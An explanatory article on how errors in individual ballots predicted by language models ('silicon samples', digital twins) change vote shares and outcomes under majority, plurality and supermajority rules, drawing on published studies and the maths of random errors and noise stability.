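# How individual simulation errors distort the outcomes of simulated votes

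## Simulated voters and how their ballots are counted

A simulated vote is a poll or election in which a language model fills in the ballots. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers describe a person to the model, ask how that person would vote, and record the answer. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people and count the answers as votes. Each prediction is a simulated voter, and all the simulated voters in one count make up a simulated electorate, which social scientists often call a silicon sample.

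Polling firms, campaigns and AI researchers are interested in simulated voters, mostly because real voters are slow and expensive to survey and some never answer. But predictions of individual votes are often wrong. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports predicting about 85% of individual votes correctly across three US presidential elections, which leaves roughly one wrong ballot in seven. How much those wrong ballots distort the outcome depends on how the ballots are counted.

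### From a profile to an outcome

Ruth is an invented voter in an invented town that is about to decide whether to close its high street to cars. Her profile describes her as a 61-year-old retired nurse and political moderate who drives most days and said in a survey two years ago that the town needs more parking.

Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), places voter profiles on a spectrum from thin to rich. The thinnest are personas that a chatbot makes up on request. Profiles in a synthetic population are richer. Together they have the same mix of traits as the real population, but none copies a particular person. The richest is the digital twin, a copy of one real person. Ruth's profile is a digital twin, the only kind with a real ballot to compare with the simulated one.

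Twins can be very detailed. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew Research Center gave the model each panel member's age, education, income, church attendance, votes in 2022 and 2024 and much else, along with 71 further answers from an earlier survey and some observations about the person that a second model had written in the role of a social scientist.

The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains the profile, the question and the options. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Suppose that for Ruth it assigns 0.62 to "no" and 0.38 to "yes".

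A ballot records a single choice, so the researcher has to convert Ruth's 0.62 probability of voting "no" into a vote. The standard way, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), is to call the model once per persona and treat the reply as one random draw. Ruth should then vote "no" 62% of the time. Another way is to record a "no" whenever its probability is above 0.5. Qi and colleagues ask several times and keep the most frequent answer, which comes closer to this cutoff rule the more often they ask. The researcher can also skip the ballot and add 0.62 of a vote to the total for "no" and 0.38 to the total for the other option. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses this method for the Czech parliamentary election of 2021.

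This choice can change the count a good deal. Suppose the town has a hundred people with exactly Ruth's profile, and the model is right that 62 of them vote "no" and 38 vote "yes". Cutting at one half produces a hundred "no" ballots. Of these, 62 are right, which is the best anyone could expect with identical profiles, but the group's vote share is off by 38 points. Random draws get the share about right on average. But because the draws don't depend on how each person actually votes, a simulated ballot disagrees with the real one with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.47. Random draws therefore produce about 47 wrong ballots on average instead of 38, but a much more accurate total.

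Finally, an aggregation rule turns the ballots into an outcome. Under majority rule, an option wins if it gets more than half of the votes. Under plurality rule, an option wins if it gets more votes than any other, even if that is less than half. With two options and no tie, both rules pick the same winner.

### Ballot errors, share errors and outcome flips

Ruth's simulated ballot was a "no", but on the day she votes "yes". This is a ballot error, meaning a simulated ballot that differs from the one the person cast, or would cast. A share error is the gap between an option's simulated and real share of the vote, in percentage points. An outcome flip is a simulated result whose winner, or set of winners, differs from the real one.

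A smaller version of the town has ten voters, six for "yes" and four for "no". Three simulations of that vote each get two ballots wrong, so all three are 80% accurate.

| The two wrong ballots | Simulated count, yes to no | Share error | Simulated winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (really "yes") and one real "no" voter | 6 to 4 | 0 points | yes |
| Two real "no" voters | 8 to 2 | 20 points | yes |
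| Ruth and one other real "yes" voter | 4 to 6 | 20 points | no (outcome flip) |

If the model swaps Ruth's vote with a "no" voter's, the two errors cancel and can't be detected from the totals alone. If it turns two "no" voters into "yes" voters, the "yes" share is 20 points too high, but "yes" still wins. If it turns two "yes" voters into "no" voters, the share is 20 points too low and "yes" no longer wins, so the cars stay.

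Majority and plurality rules use only the vote totals, so a simulation can flip the outcome only if it gets the vote shares wrong. If every real voter has exactly one simulated counterpart, wrong shares also mean that at least one individual ballot is wrong. This doesn't hold for a synthetic population. If it contains too many pensioners, for example, the total will be wrong even if every simulated voter behaves just as such a person would.

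Whether an error in one ballot changes the outcome also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the ten voters are choosing between three sites for a library, and the real vote is 4 for the park, 3 for the station and 3 for the school. The park wins under plurality, but under majority rule nobody wins and the town has to vote again. If the model wrongly moves one voter from the park to the station, the count becomes 3, 4 and 3. The station then wins under plurality, while majority rule still produces no winner.

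### The first silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2022; journal version 2023) introduced the term "silicon sampling". The researchers took respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each person's answers about race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other topics into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then completed a sentence beginning "In [year], I voted for". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name and counted a probability above one half as a vote for that candidate.

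The backstories were there to fix a particular problem. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model that has learned from their text will not give a fair national total if someone simply asks for one. Write V for the vote and B for the backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The model is used only to estimate P(V | B), how people with a given backstory vote, while P(B), how common each backstory is, comes from the survey. The correction works as long as the model estimates P(V | B) accurately.

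Mostly it did. The percentages below are of respondents who chose one of the two main parties.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Share error | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 points | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 points | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 points | 89% |

The simulation flips no result, since the Democrat leads in every row of both columns. Individual accuracy rose from one election to the next, but so did the error in the vote shares. This can happen because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If the GPT-3 shares count the same ballots as the last column (the wording leaves some doubt), then in 2012 about 8 voters in 100 moved wrongly to the Democrat and about 7 to the Republican, so the mistakes nearly cancelled. In 2020 there were fewer mistakes, but about 8.5 in 100 voters moved wrongly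 to the Republican and only 2.5 to the Democrat.

The errors were also concentrated among certain voters. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three years, but only 53% of pure independents in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues did not think of their silicon subjects as stand-ins for particular people. In a related experiment, they expected the overall distributions to match, not each individual's answer. Later work has had mixed results even on distributions. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a review of 25 studies found good fidelity for some outcomes and distorted groups or cross-cultural deviations for others.

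In *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a larger scale, using Twitter users instead of survey respondents. They started with 171 million tweets from 2020 and kept users who had written more than 30 posts in English, which left about a million people. Tweets don't include demographic or political labels, so the researchers trained classifiers to predict each user's gender, age group, race, ideology and party from their posts.

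They then needed a sample for each state with the right mix of people. Their sources gave totals for each trait separately, but they wanted the number of people with each combination of traits, such as older conservative women. They estimated these numbers by iterative proportional fitting, which means filling a table with starting guesses, scaling the rows to match the known totals for one trait, scaling the columns to match the totals for another, and repeating until the table roughly matches all the totals. They used the table to draw about one simulated voter for every 10,000 inhabitants. They gave the model each voter's traits and, in the fullest version, some old tweets, asked it for a vote, and added up the votes by state.

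Zhang and colleagues scored individual answers, state vote shares and state winners (47 of 51 correct in their largest run, counting Washington, D.C.), which are close to the three levels above. But they scored the individual answers against the real answers of 1,000 survey respondents, and did not have the real votes of the Twitter users whose ballots they counted. So when a state's share is wrong, there is no way to trace the error to particular ballots. It might come from the predicted votes, or from a classifier that mislabeled a moderate as a conservative.

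### What people want simulated votes for

*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) suggests simulating a public to decide how a chatbot should behave when reasonable people disagree, for example when a user asks about abortion. At the time, companies were mostly settling such questions on their own. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published the proposal in March 2023 on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

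Leike's plan is based on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, debate it and decide. Developers first collect questions that depend on values. They pay people from many backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. They then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two that the participant has written about their upbringing, politics and formative experiences. Leike thought demographic data would be a poor substitute for these accounts, because people within any one demographic group disagree so much. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and an aggregation rule turns the result into an answer. Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT for contesting a reply, which would immediately start such a deliberation.

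Leike argued for simulation because of cost, since a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an AI system raises millions of value questions. Leike did not want simulation to replace human decisions, and wrote that people should always take part in the important ones.

For the last step, Leike considered debate until the participants reach a compromise, an ordinary or ranked vote, and quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes, at a rising price, on the issues they care about most. The post lists the plan's heavy reliance on this step as a drawback, since a bad rule could spoil all the earlier work. Leike thought the measure closest to what matters was whether the simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one. This tests for outcome flips, but it is the most expensive test on Leike's list because someone has to convene the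 real mini-public.

Simulated voters can also fill in for people who do not vote. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, studied this with data from US elections and from Aarau in Switzerland, where residents voted on how to spend part of a public budget. They identified the voters most likely to abstain because of weak digital skills, little interest in politics or distrust of institutions. These made up 27% to 48% of the Aarau voters, depending on the definition. They then had language models cast those voters' ballots and counted them together with the human ones. The same approach could be extended to digital representatives, models that vote on a person's behalf. Mixing simulated and human ballots limits the damage somewhat, since only the simulated ballots can be wrong. If a third of the ballots are simulated and 15% of those are wrong, 5% of all ballots are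 wrong.

Companies already use simulated respondents in polls. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that a figure the news site Axios cited in March 2026, on how much people trust their doctors and nurses, came from Aaru, a start-up that questions AI personas instead of people. The Axios article did not at first mention this. Another company told Key that it was building synthetic respondents to guide canvassers in a British mayoral election. In academic research, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model personas as a pre-election poll for the US midterms.

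Pew Research Center reran three of its 2026 surveys on digital twins, using Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The twins' answer shares were off by an average of 12 points (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). Most of the questions were about opinions, which are probably harder to predict than a vote between two parties, because a person's party largely predicts their vote. Still, an error of 12 points would be larger than the lead in almost any contested election.

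These uses do not all need the same kind of accuracy. Someone who has a model vote in their place has reason to care whether that one ballot is right. A pollster can tolerate any number of wrong ballots if the vote shares are right, and Leike's mini-public only needs to reach the right decision. A bigger simulated electorate won't necessarily help any of them, because asking the model again does not remove a mistake it makes every time. Qi and colleagues found demographic groups whose simulated vote share was off by 10 points or more, even though individual accuracy stayed near 85%, because the mistakes within a group tended to favor the same side. Assessing any simulated vote therefore requires finding out which individual errors still affect the result once the ballots are counted.

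## What it means for a simulated vote to match a real one

Under the strictest standard, a simulated vote matches a real one only if every simulated voter casts the same ballot as the person it represents. A looser standard requires only the same distribution of ballots, meaning the same number of each kind, no matter who cast them. A still looser one requires only the same outcome, even if the numbers differ. Under the loosest standard, even a different outcome counts as a match if it is worth as much to the participants. Suppose the real vote puts a new library in the park and the simulated vote puts it by the station. If every resident is equally happy with both sites, the error harms no one, though in most votes a wrong winner will leave some people much worse off.

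When the aggregation rule depends only on totals, a simulation that meets one of these standards also meets all the looser ones. But improving a simulation on one standard doesn't always improve it on another. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that training a model to match the distribution of human answers can make its individual predictions less accurate. A simulation can also match the average without matching the distribution. In one test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' average scores were close to those of the people they copied, but their scores varied less.

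The distribution also has to cover whole ballots, not just the votes on each option separately. If 60% of voters say yes to a library and 60% say yes to a swimming pool, anywhere from 20% to 60% may have said yes to both, and the result of a rule for dividing a budget may depend on that share. With several options, an intermediate standard requires only that the same option win each head-to-head comparison in the simulated vote as in the real one.

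### Why an exact copy is the wrong test

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) precisely defines the loosest standard. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted language models to stand in for absent members of a group making a decision.

A group decision can be described as a series of steps. At each step, the participants see the current state of the discussion, x, and each takes an action, u, such as writing an opinion or casting a ballot. Their behavior, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A mechanism, τ, turns the state and the actions into the next state, and the last state is the outcome, ω. An aggregation rule is a mechanism with a single step. Each participant gets a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that participant.

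The obvious test of a representative is whether it is a clone. If π* is the real behavior and π̃ the simulated one, a clone satisfies

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every state x and every action u.

Jarrett and colleagues think this test is too strong because it counts differences that have no effect. A representative that raises the same objection in different words is not a clone, but the group may still reach the same decision. They also think the test is too weak because small differences can grow over several steps. For example, a slightly milder opinion can lead to a different draft, which then draws different objections.

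The criticism that cloning is weak applies only to approximate cloning. The paper's mathematics implies that an exact clone would lead to the same outcomes over any number of steps. But being 95% right at every step does not guarantee that the outcome will be 95% right. A one-round vote has no later steps, but the voting rule alone can magnify errors, as in the ten-voter town where two wrong ballots reversed the result.

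Jarrett and colleagues define three sets of behavior that could count as equivalent to the real one. The smallest contains only clones. The other two depend on a class of mechanisms, 𝒯, and a class of functions, 𝒬, which assign values to situations. For any function Q in 𝒬, the expected value one step ahead is

(B Q)(x, u) = E[Q(x′, u′)],

where the mechanism produces the next state x′ and the participants then choose their next actions u′. Two behaviors are equivalent over one step if this value is the same for both, for every mechanism in 𝒯 and every function in 𝒬. They are equivalent over a whole episode if they lead to the same expected payoffs by the end.

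Every clone is equivalent over one step. And if each step preserves all the values, so does a chain of steps, so behavior that is equivalent over one step is also equivalent over the whole episode (as long as 𝒬 contains the functions that the calculation produces along the way). The reverse can fail. Suppose the mechanism ignores spelling. A representative with perfect spelling will then lead to the same payoffs as a person who makes typos, but a function that counts typos would tell them apart after one step. If 𝒯 and 𝒬 contain every possible mechanism and function, only clones pass the one-step test. Jarrett and colleagues therefore prefer the whole-episode test, and measure how far a simulation falls short of it:

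Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ in 𝒯 and Q in 𝒬 of L(E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃).

Here Q gives one payoff for each participant, and L is some measure of the gap between the two lists of expected payoffs. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and zero means equivalence. The score is the gap under whichever mechanism and payoffs make it largest.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argued that a program's model of its surroundings only needs to be right about what matters for the plans the program has to compare. Jarrett and colleagues apply this to models of people.

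All four standards for a simulated vote fit this formula. If 𝒯 contains only the rule in use and 𝒬 only the voters' actual payoffs, a score of zero means the simulated outcome has the same value as the real one. If 𝒬 also contains the functions that equal 1 for one outcome and 0 for all others, a score of zero means the outcome is the same. If every rule that depends only on totals is then added to 𝒯, a score of zero means the distribution of ballots is the same. Once 𝒯 contains all remaining rules too, including "do whatever Ruth voted for", a score of zero means the simulation gives the right ballot for each person, or the right probabilities if the person wavers.

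### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested their representatives on recorded discussions among people in the UK. Groups of three to five typed their opinions on a divisive question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A mediator, also a language model, combined the opinions into a draft statement. Each participant critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data cover 1,662 of these episodes and 2,290 people.

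The representatives generated only the critiques. Each one's input was the draft, the participant's real opinion on the question, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to predict the real critiques in 1,332 episodes, and tested them on 330 episodes with different people and questions. In trials with the smaller model, demographic profiles alone worked much worse than a person's past opinions and critiques, and adding demographics to these made almost no difference.

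In the test, the mediator revised each draft using simulated critiques, and the researchers compared the result with the statement based on real critiques. Another model estimated how much each participant would agree with each statement. Critiques from untrained models lowered the estimated agreement significantly, while those from the trained models lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced the critiques of the whole group.

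Some of those critiques were clearly wrong. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model generated a critique for this person that supported the draft, while the larger one's version included the worry. The mediator probably masked some of these errors. When a separate model scored the statements, replacing one critique with the smallest untrained model's attempt left a 13% gap to the best possible score, and replacing all of them left a 30% gap. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mediator's tendency to ignore outlying critiques.

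The experiment was a much easier test than the one the definition requires. It used one mediator and averaged the gaps, whereas the definition uses the worst gap over a class of mechanisms. The participants' real opinions had already shaped the draft, so the simulation only had to supply the last contribution. No person rated the new statements, which Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The NeurIPS conference listed *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* in 2023, so the models are also old by now.

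### The right winner, then a different rule

Under the definition, a simulation that predicts a third of the voters incorrectly can still be a perfect representative if it produces the right winner, as long as the voting rule stays the same.

Take a town with 90 voters in two wards, again deciding whether to ban cars from the high street. Simulations A and B below each get 30 of the 90 ballots wrong. Counts show yes votes first, then no votes.

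| | Whole town | North ward | South ward | Majority rule | Two-thirds needed | Each ward decides for its own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vote | 50 to 40 | 35 to 10 | 15 to 30 | ban | no ban | ban in the north only |
| Simulation A | 70 to 20 | 35 to 10 | 35 to 10 | ban | ban | ban in both |
| Simulation B | 50 to 40 | 20 to 25 | 30 to 15 | ban | no ban | ban in the south only |

If 𝒯 contains only majority rule, both simulations score zero. If the town applies a two-thirds rule to the same ballots, Simulation A gets the outcome wrong because most of its errors went the same way. Simulation B has the right totals, so it gets the right outcome under any rule that depends only on them. But it swapped voters between the wards, so it gets both wards wrong if each ward decides for itself.

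The example also shows how much depends on L, which the definition leaves open. Suppose each voter gets a payoff of 1 if the outcome is the one they voted for and 0 otherwise. Under the two-thirds rule, the real vote satisfies the 40 "no" voters, and simulation A would satisfy the 50 "yes" voters. Every voter's payoff is wrong by the maximum amount, but the average payoff rises only from 0.44 to 0.56. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the simulation had slightly improved on the real vote, and would miss that it had reversed the outcome.

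A claim that simulated voters represent a town is incomplete unless it specifies which voting rules it covers. This complicates proposals like Leike's, which leaves the choice of rule open. The more rules the simulated ballots might be counted under, the more closely each one must match that person's real ballot.

### How consistent people are with themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a simulated person may not have a single right answer to match. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked respondents the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't notice. On average across 53 surveys, 23% changed their answer. The rate depends heavily on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer about environmental regulation on a complicated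 seven-point scale.

Jenke and King think much of this is randomness in how people decide. In one experiment they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for votes in four races. Voting for A every time gives the best odds, but 45% of people split their votes. Some changes may not be random. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and found that models trained on different sessions with the same people made significantly different predictions. A twin built from last month's answers may have copied a person accurately then but get their vote wrong now because they have changed their mind.

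Reports of past votes can be much steadier, depending on when the pollster asks. The polling firm YouGov followed about 17,000 Americans who had reported their vote just after the 2020 election. Two years later, 98% of Biden voters and 97% of Trump voters gave the same answer, but only 77% and 74% did in the weeks before the 2024 election. *Vote recall* (2014), which used a Dutch panel of 29,955 people, traced such inconsistency to forgetting, a lack of real opinions and cognitive bias.

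A consistent answer can also be false. In *Validation: What Big Data Reveal About Survey Misreporting and the Real Electorate*, Ansolabehere and Hersh checked survey answers against voting records from all fifty US states and found that politically engaged nonvoters consistently claim to have voted. A simulation that reproduces this claim matches the survey but counts a vote that was never cast.

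Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and repeated the surveys two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and other survey answers to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. It got 72.8% right, and the participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the relative accuracy is about 92%. A widely quoted figure of 85% comes from an earlier version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is also a relative figure,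 not the share of answers the model got right.

These ratios make the simulations look better than they are, because even a simulation with no information about individuals scores well above zero. Predicting the most common answer for everyone gets 59.3% of Park and colleagues' questions right, a relative accuracy of 75%. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of 2,058 people and gave partial credit for near misses on numerical scales, so random guessing scored 59.2%. The last column below shows how much of the gap between its baseline and human self-consistency each simulation closed.

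| Simulation | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Relative accuracy | Baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 67% |
| Park and colleagues, demographics only | 60.4% | 79.5% | 76% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 5% |
| Toubia and colleagues, earlier survey answers | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 56% |

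When a simulation uses only demographics, a relative accuracy of 76% reflects almost no knowledge of the individual. The last columns for the two studies aren't comparable, because one study's baseline is random guessing, which is easier to beat than the other's.

Self-consistency is not a true ceiling either. Suppose Ruth wavers, saying "no" 70% of the time, independently of what she said before. Her two answers are then like two of the random draws described earlier, and they agree only 58% of the time. An exact clone would also match her 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts "no" would be right 70% of the time.

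By the same reasoning, Jenke and King's average flip rate of 23% limits prediction accuracy to somewhere between 77% and about 87%. The limit is 77% if 46% of people answer by coin toss and the rest always give the same answer. If everyone is equally likely to flip, predicting each person's likelier answer would be right about 87% of the time.

The time between the two surveys also affects relative accuracy. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that real changes in people's opinions show up as unreliability in a retest. That study used a gap of ten days for one survey and two years for another. A longer gap usually lowers self-consistency, which raises the relative accuracy of the same simulation. For example, Qi and colleagues predicted 85% of votes correctly. Their relative accuracy would be 88% if people repeated their vote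 97% of the time and, in an extreme case, 113% if people did so only 75% of the time.

A simulation may get a person's vote wrong because people don't always answer the same way twice, but this is a weak explanation for a wrong total. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. In the first round 45.1% refused, and 44.8% refused when the same people answered again, compared with 4% of their digital twins.

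## Random, independent errors in a two-option vote

Nearly all of the digital twins' errors on the vaccine question went the same way. Suppose instead that the model switches each ballot to the other option with the same probability e, whichever way the person really voted, and that its errors on different voters are independent. With enough voters, majority rule can still produce the correct outcome when many ballots are switched. Under a two-thirds rule, that many errors often change the outcome, and adding voters may make a wrong outcome more likely.

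### The margin shrinks but keeps its sign

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether to ban cars from the high street, 520 "yes" and 480 "no", and the model gets 30% of the ballots wrong at random. On average, 156 "yes" ballots turn into "no" and 144 "no" ballots turn into "yes", so the simulated count is 508 to 492. "Yes" loses 12 votes overall because it started with more ballots, but it stays ahead.

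If the real "yes" share is p, the simulated share is on average

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

The first term on the left is the share of voters who favor "yes" and are simulated correctly, and the second is the share who favor "no" but are simulated as "yes". The right side rearranges this sum to show that the distance from one half, and therefore the margin, is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3 this factor is 0.4, so a 4-point margin shrinks to 1.6 points. The margin disappears only at e = 0.5, when the simulated ballots are no more accurate than coin tosses, and it changes sign only if the model is wrong more often than right.

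The error in the vote share equals the fraction of wrong ballots, e, times the margin, so it is largest in lopsided votes. With 15% of ballots wrong, a 52% share falls to 51.4%, and an 80% share falls to 71%.

All this depends on the two sides having the same error rate. Random draws for the hundred people with Ruth's profile switched 38% of the 62 "no" ballots and 62% of the 38 "yes" ballots. That is about 24 ballots in each direction, so the margin didn't shrink.

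### How often the wrong side wins

The count of 508 to 492 is an average, and a single simulation can differ from it. The standard deviation of the count, roughly its typical distance from the average, is √(n × e × (1 − e)) for n voters and an error rate of e. With 1,000 voters and 30% errors, that is about 14.5 votes. "Yes" loses if its count drops by more than 8, from 508 to below 500. A drop of 8 votes is 0.55 standard deviations, so on a normal curve "Yes" loses about 29% of the time.

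With 10,000 voters, the cushion grows tenfold, to 80 votes, while the standard deviation only grows to about 46. The wrong side then wins about 4% of the time. With 100,000 voters it wins about once in 60 million simulations. For a real margin m, written as a fraction, the general formula is

P(outcome flip) ≈ Φ(−√n × m(1 − 2e) / (2√(e(1 − e)))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. It gives these chances of an outcome flip in a 52 to 48 vote:

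| Ballots wrong | 1,000 voters | 10,000 voters | 100,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 30% | 29% | 4% | almost never |
| 45% | 45% | 34% | 10% |

Even a model that is barely better than a coin flip gets the winner right if there are enough voters. The Marquis de Condorcet published this idea, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. As Mossel explains in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet imagined voters who each independently have the same chance, above one half, of picking the better of two options. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. In a simulated vote, the "better" option is the one that won the real vote. In the example above, a randomly picked simulated ballot favors that option with probability 0.508.

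In mid-November 2000, Al Gore led the national popular vote in the US presidential election by 207,694 out of about 99 million ballots. Cipra (2000), in *A Popular Fix for Fuzzy Math?*, judged this lead safe even if 10% of the ballots were miscounted at random. But George W. Bush led in Florida by only about 300 votes out of 5.8 million. By the formula above, random errors in 1% of the Florida ballots would put the wrong candidate ahead about 27% of the time.

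Simulated voters often represent a larger population, which adds sampling error. If 1,000 people are randomly sampled from a city that splits 52 to 48, and 30% of their simulated ballots are wrong, the simulation will have the wrong winner about 31% of the time. A poll of the same 1,000 people would have the wrong winner about 10% of the time, and a poll of only 160 real people would do about as badly as the simulation. In a close race, n simulated voters with random errors show who is ahead about as reliably as (1 − 2e)² × n real voters, where e is the error rate. At a 15% error rate, 1,000 simulated voters are therefore about as reliable as 500 real ones.

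### Supermajority rules

Random errors pull every result toward 50%. This never carries a result across the threshold for majority rule, which is also 50%, but it can pull a passing result below the threshold for a two-thirds rule.

Suppose 70% of voters support a change to the town charter, which needs two thirds to pass, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each ballot wrong. Simulated support is on average 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, just under two thirds, so the simulated proposal usually fails although the real one passes. Simulating more voters makes this wrong result more likely, because the simulated share varies less around 66%. The simulated proposal still passes about a quarter of the time with 1,000 voters, about 1% of the time with 10,000, and practically never with 100,000.

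For a threshold t above one half, simulated support reaches t on average only if real support is at least

1/2 + (t − 1/2) / (1 − 2e).

Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 71% real support to pass on average when 10% of simulated ballots are wrong, 74% when 15% are wrong, and 92% when 30% are wrong. If more than a third are wrong, even a unanimous proposal fails on average. When the threshold is below one half, errors can instead pass a proposal that lacks enough real support. For example, if 40% of a council can force an inquiry and only 35% want one, a 20% error rate raises simulated support to 41% on average.

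Anyone who knows e can undo the shrinkage by solving the first formula for p:

p = (simulated share − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the charter vote this gives (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the correct 70%. Some surveys and voting systems deliberately add random errors to protect privacy, and can correct for them in this way. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) traces this technique, called randomized response, to a 1965 paper by Warner. Each voter scrambles their own vote before sending it, so nobody can be sure how any one person voted. In the version in *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* (2022), a voter's true vote goes through with probability ρ, and otherwise a fair coin picks one of the two options. The coin picks the true vote half the time, so a ballot is wrong with probability (1 − ρ)/2.

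The designers of such a system choose ρ, so they know e exactly. Finding e for a language model requires comparing its predictions with real ballots, and its error rate may differ between "yes" and "no" voters.

### Noise stability

Mathematicians have also studied how often random errors of this kind change the winner across all the ways people might have voted, rather than for one fixed split such as 52 to 48. They measure this with the voting rule's noise stability, which is the chance that the winner stays the same minus the chance that it changes. *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008) describes the usual model, in which every voter picks one of two parties by tossing a fair coin and each ballot then switches with probability e.

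For majority rule with many voters, the result is

P(outcome flip) = arccos(1 − 2e) / π, or about (2/π)√e when e is small.

The arccosine can be derived by scoring each vote as +1 or −1 and adding up the real votes and the recorded votes separately. With many voters, both totals follow a normal curve, and the correlation between them is 1 − 2e. The winner changes when the totals have opposite signs.

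*Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) treats this as a geometry problem. Two fixed directions on a flat surface are separated by an angle θ whose cosine is 1 − 2e, and an arrow points in a random direction. The distance the arrow reaches along one fixed direction represents the real total, and the distance along the other represents the recorded total. The two totals have opposite signs only if the arrow lands in one of two wedges, each of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the chance of opposite signs is θ/π. The statistician William Sheppard published this formula in 1899.

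If 1% of ballots are wrong, the formula gives a 6.4% chance of an outcome flip. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) reports 4.5% for a corruption rate of 1%. This figure is lower because Heilman replaces each corrupted vote with a coin toss, as in randomized response, and half of these tosses restore the original vote. Only 0.5% of ballots end up wrong, and the formula also gives 4.5% for e = 0.005.

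The formula gives a 25% chance that the outcome flips when 15% of ballots are wrong, regardless of the number of voters. In the 52 to 48 vote with 10,000 voters, however, the same error rate flipped the outcome only 0.004% of the time.

### Fair coins produce tiny margins

The results differ because voters who toss fair coins almost never split 52 to 48 in a large electorate. With n voters, each option's vote share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, as Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) note in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The typical margin between the options is therefore about 1 point with 10,000 voters and 0.1 points with a million.

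This also explains the square root of e. About e × n ballots switch, but they switch in both directions, so the net change is only around √(e × n) votes. The real lead is around √n votes, so the chance that the errors outweigh it is roughly √(e × n)/√n, or √e. This chance doesn't depend on n because the net change and the lead shrink at the same rate, relative to the total, as the electorate grows.

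Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss model against US and European elections and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, the chance that a single vote decides an election would be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. In the data, it is roughly proportional to 1/n, because large electorates produce far fewer close results than coin tosses would.

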